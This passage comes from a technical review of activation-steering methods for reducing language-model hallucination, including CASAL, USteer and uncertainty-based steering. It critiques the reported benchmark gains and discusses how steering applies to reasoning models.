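Yang and colleagues report an even larger improvement when they trained on TriviaQA and tested on EntityQA, where the hallucination rate fell from 50.7% to 11.7%. But the starting rate and accuracy are identical to those for TriviaQA's web questions, which suggests a copying error. The size of the improvement is therefore doubtful, though the final rate may be correct.

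CASAL and steering with a fixed vector during generation had similar hallucination rates on unknown questions, but the fixed vector reduced accuracy on questions the model could previously answer. CASAL also left scores on general knowledge, mathematics and science tests almost unchanged. In a vision-language model, it lowered hallucination on questions about food from 72.4% to 33.3%, but abstention on known questions rose from 13.9% to 25.4%.

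### USteer: steering towards lower uncertainty

*Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (Qualcomm AI Research and UC Santa Barbara, September 2026) presents USteer, a method that pushes activations the other way, towards lower uncertainty. The aim is to raise accuracy on reasoning tasks. The paper counts every wrong answer as a hallucination and doesn't measure abstention.

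The method needs no training and computes a new direction for every token. At selected upper layers, it applies the model's final normalisation and output weights to the current activation, as if the model ended there. This gives a normalised activation z and a most likely next token with output weights w. The confidence score is

g(z) = (w·z)² / |z|²

which is high when z points in nearly the same direction as w. USteer then moves the layer's activation x a fixed distance in the direction that raises the score fastest:

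x' = x + α ∇g / |∇g|

The push strengthens whichever token is already leading at that layer. It can still change the model's choice, because the leading token at an intermediate layer may differ from the one at the final layer, and later layers process the edited activation.

The next table shows accuracy before and after steering. The first two datasets test commonsense reasoning and the other two test mathematics.

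| Model | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.9% → 54.1% | 58.5% → 63.3% | 34.2% → 36.2% | 37.8% → 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 77.7% → 79.2% | 68.6% → 70.7% | 79.9% → 81.0% | 54.7% → 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 84.4% → 85.3% | 72.5% → 75.6% | 91.5% → 91.7% | 75.2% → 77.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 86.5% → 86.9% | 78.6% → 79.0% | 94.5% → 95.0% | 77.2% → 77.2% |

Accuracy rose in 15 of 16 comparisons and stayed the same in the other. Most gains are small compared with the sampling error, which is about 6 points either way on StrategyQA and AQuA. Qwen2.5-3B's gain on AQuA is one more correct answer. Comparing the same questions before and after steering would be a more sensitive test. The team also tuned α for each dataset, and three of the four test sets are validation or development sets. If the tuning used the test questions, the reported gains are somewhat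 too high.

Repeated sampling gives better evidence. Llama-3.2-1B answered CommonsenseQA five times at each of four temperatures, which control how randomly it chooses tokens. USteer raised average accuracy by 2.0 to 3.3 points at each temperature. The reported intervals cover variation between runs but not between sets of questions, so they are stronger evidence of improvement on this dataset than of improvement in reasoning generally.

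The improvement was largest where the model was least confident. Across the four datasets, Llama-3.2-1B gained 2.6 points overall. It gained 14.4 points on the least confident twentieth of answers, 6.7 on the least confident quarter and about 1.2 on the other three-quarters. The Qualcomm team acknowledges that steering towards confidence may reinforce an answer that is both confident and wrong.

The reason USteer works is less clear. The team says it works because high scores tend to go with correct answers, but on StrategyQA the score barely separated Llama-3.2-1B's right and wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.52 in the last three layers. Yet the largest gain in the table, 4.8 points, was on that dataset. Either the gain is partly due to chance or USteer helps for another reason.

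### Why more doubt and less doubt can both reduce hallucination

Steering towards either more or less doubt lowers the number of confident wrong answers. More doubt can turn a wrong answer into an abstention or a hedged answer, while less doubt can turn it into a correct one if the model already favours the correct answer.

Suppose a model chooses between two answers to each of 100 questions and gives its favourite a 60% probability. The favourite is right on 70 questions and wrong on 30. If the model samples its answers, it gets

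0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 30 = 46

questions wrong on average. If steering makes it always choose its favourite, it gets 30 wrong and 70 right. Steering towards more doubt could also lower the count to 30, by making the model abstain on about a third of the questions. With the same uncertainty on every question, it couldn't choose which answers to withhold, and only about 35 correct answers would remain.

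Removing doubt raises the number of wrong answers from 18 to 30 on the 30 questions where the favourite answer is wrong. Repeated samples would previously have disagreed on these questions, but they now give the same wrong answer every time, so semantic entropy is zero. Confident hallucinations therefore rise, even though total hallucinations fall. If the favourite were wrong on more than half the questions, the total would rise too.

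USteer's main tests already used the most likely token at each step, so this example doesn't fully apply to them. But its sampling tests show some of the same narrowing. At the highest temperature, the average probability of the chosen tokens rose from 0.675 to 0.719, and the number of different answers in five attempts fell from 2.37 to 2.20. USteer doesn't report these figures separately for right and wrong answers, so it isn't clear whether confidence in the remaining errors rose.

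Unanswerable questions pose a greater risk because the model has no correct answer to reach. USteer's datasets contain no such questions. They also don't offer abstention, so W / (W + A) would be 100% with or without steering, however many answers steering corrected. In a test that allowed abstention, steering a model towards certainty could improve its accuracy and still make it guess more often when it doesn't know the answer.

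Ji's method uses disagreement among samples to decide how much doubt to add, and USteer reduces that disagreement. Applying USteer first could make the samples agree on a wrong answer, and Ji's method would then add no doubt to it.

### What has been tested in reasoning models

None of these steering results comes from a long reasoning trace. Ji's four models are instruct models, and Yang and colleagues leave reasoning models for future work. USteer's models write out some steps, but the prompts contain short worked examples, and responses averaged about 35 tokens where the team measured length. Qwen3-32B can produce much longer traces, but the team didn't test steering on them with these prompts. Artificial Analysis's figures cover reasoning models, but without steering.

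The closest comparison in reasoning models comes from training. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to mark each step of a trace as reliable or unreliable and to base the final answer on the reliable steps. To create training examples, they checked the claims in each step against search results and had GPT-5 rewrite the answers to remove or soften unreliable content. In a sample of 1,000 answers, this rewriting raised the average share of supported claims from 67.8% to 79.8%.

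The tests used long answers that contain many claims, such as biographies. The main score combines P, the share of claims that search results support, with R, which measures whether the answer contains enough supported claims:

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

An answer with no supported claims scores zero, so abstaining is penalized. Averaged over five test sets, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 65.6 to 70.6 and Qwen3-14B's from 67.5 to 73.1. Training the models to abstain lowered their scores to 30.2 and 44.2, respectively.

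These results suggest that whole-answer abstention is a poor way to reduce hallucination in long answers, because it discards the correct claims along with the wrong ones. Ji's method could have the same problem, since it sets one steering strength for the whole response.

Ji's method would also need changes before researchers could use it with a reasoning model. Adding the vector at every token would put doubt into the trace, and in Vitenko's tests extra doubt there led to more checking but no clear gain in accuracy. A more direct test would be to sample several traces, calculate semantic entropy from their final answers, and steer only while the model writes its answer. Researchers could then count correct, wrong, hedged and abstained answers before and after steering to see whether the results for direct answers also hold for reasoning models.
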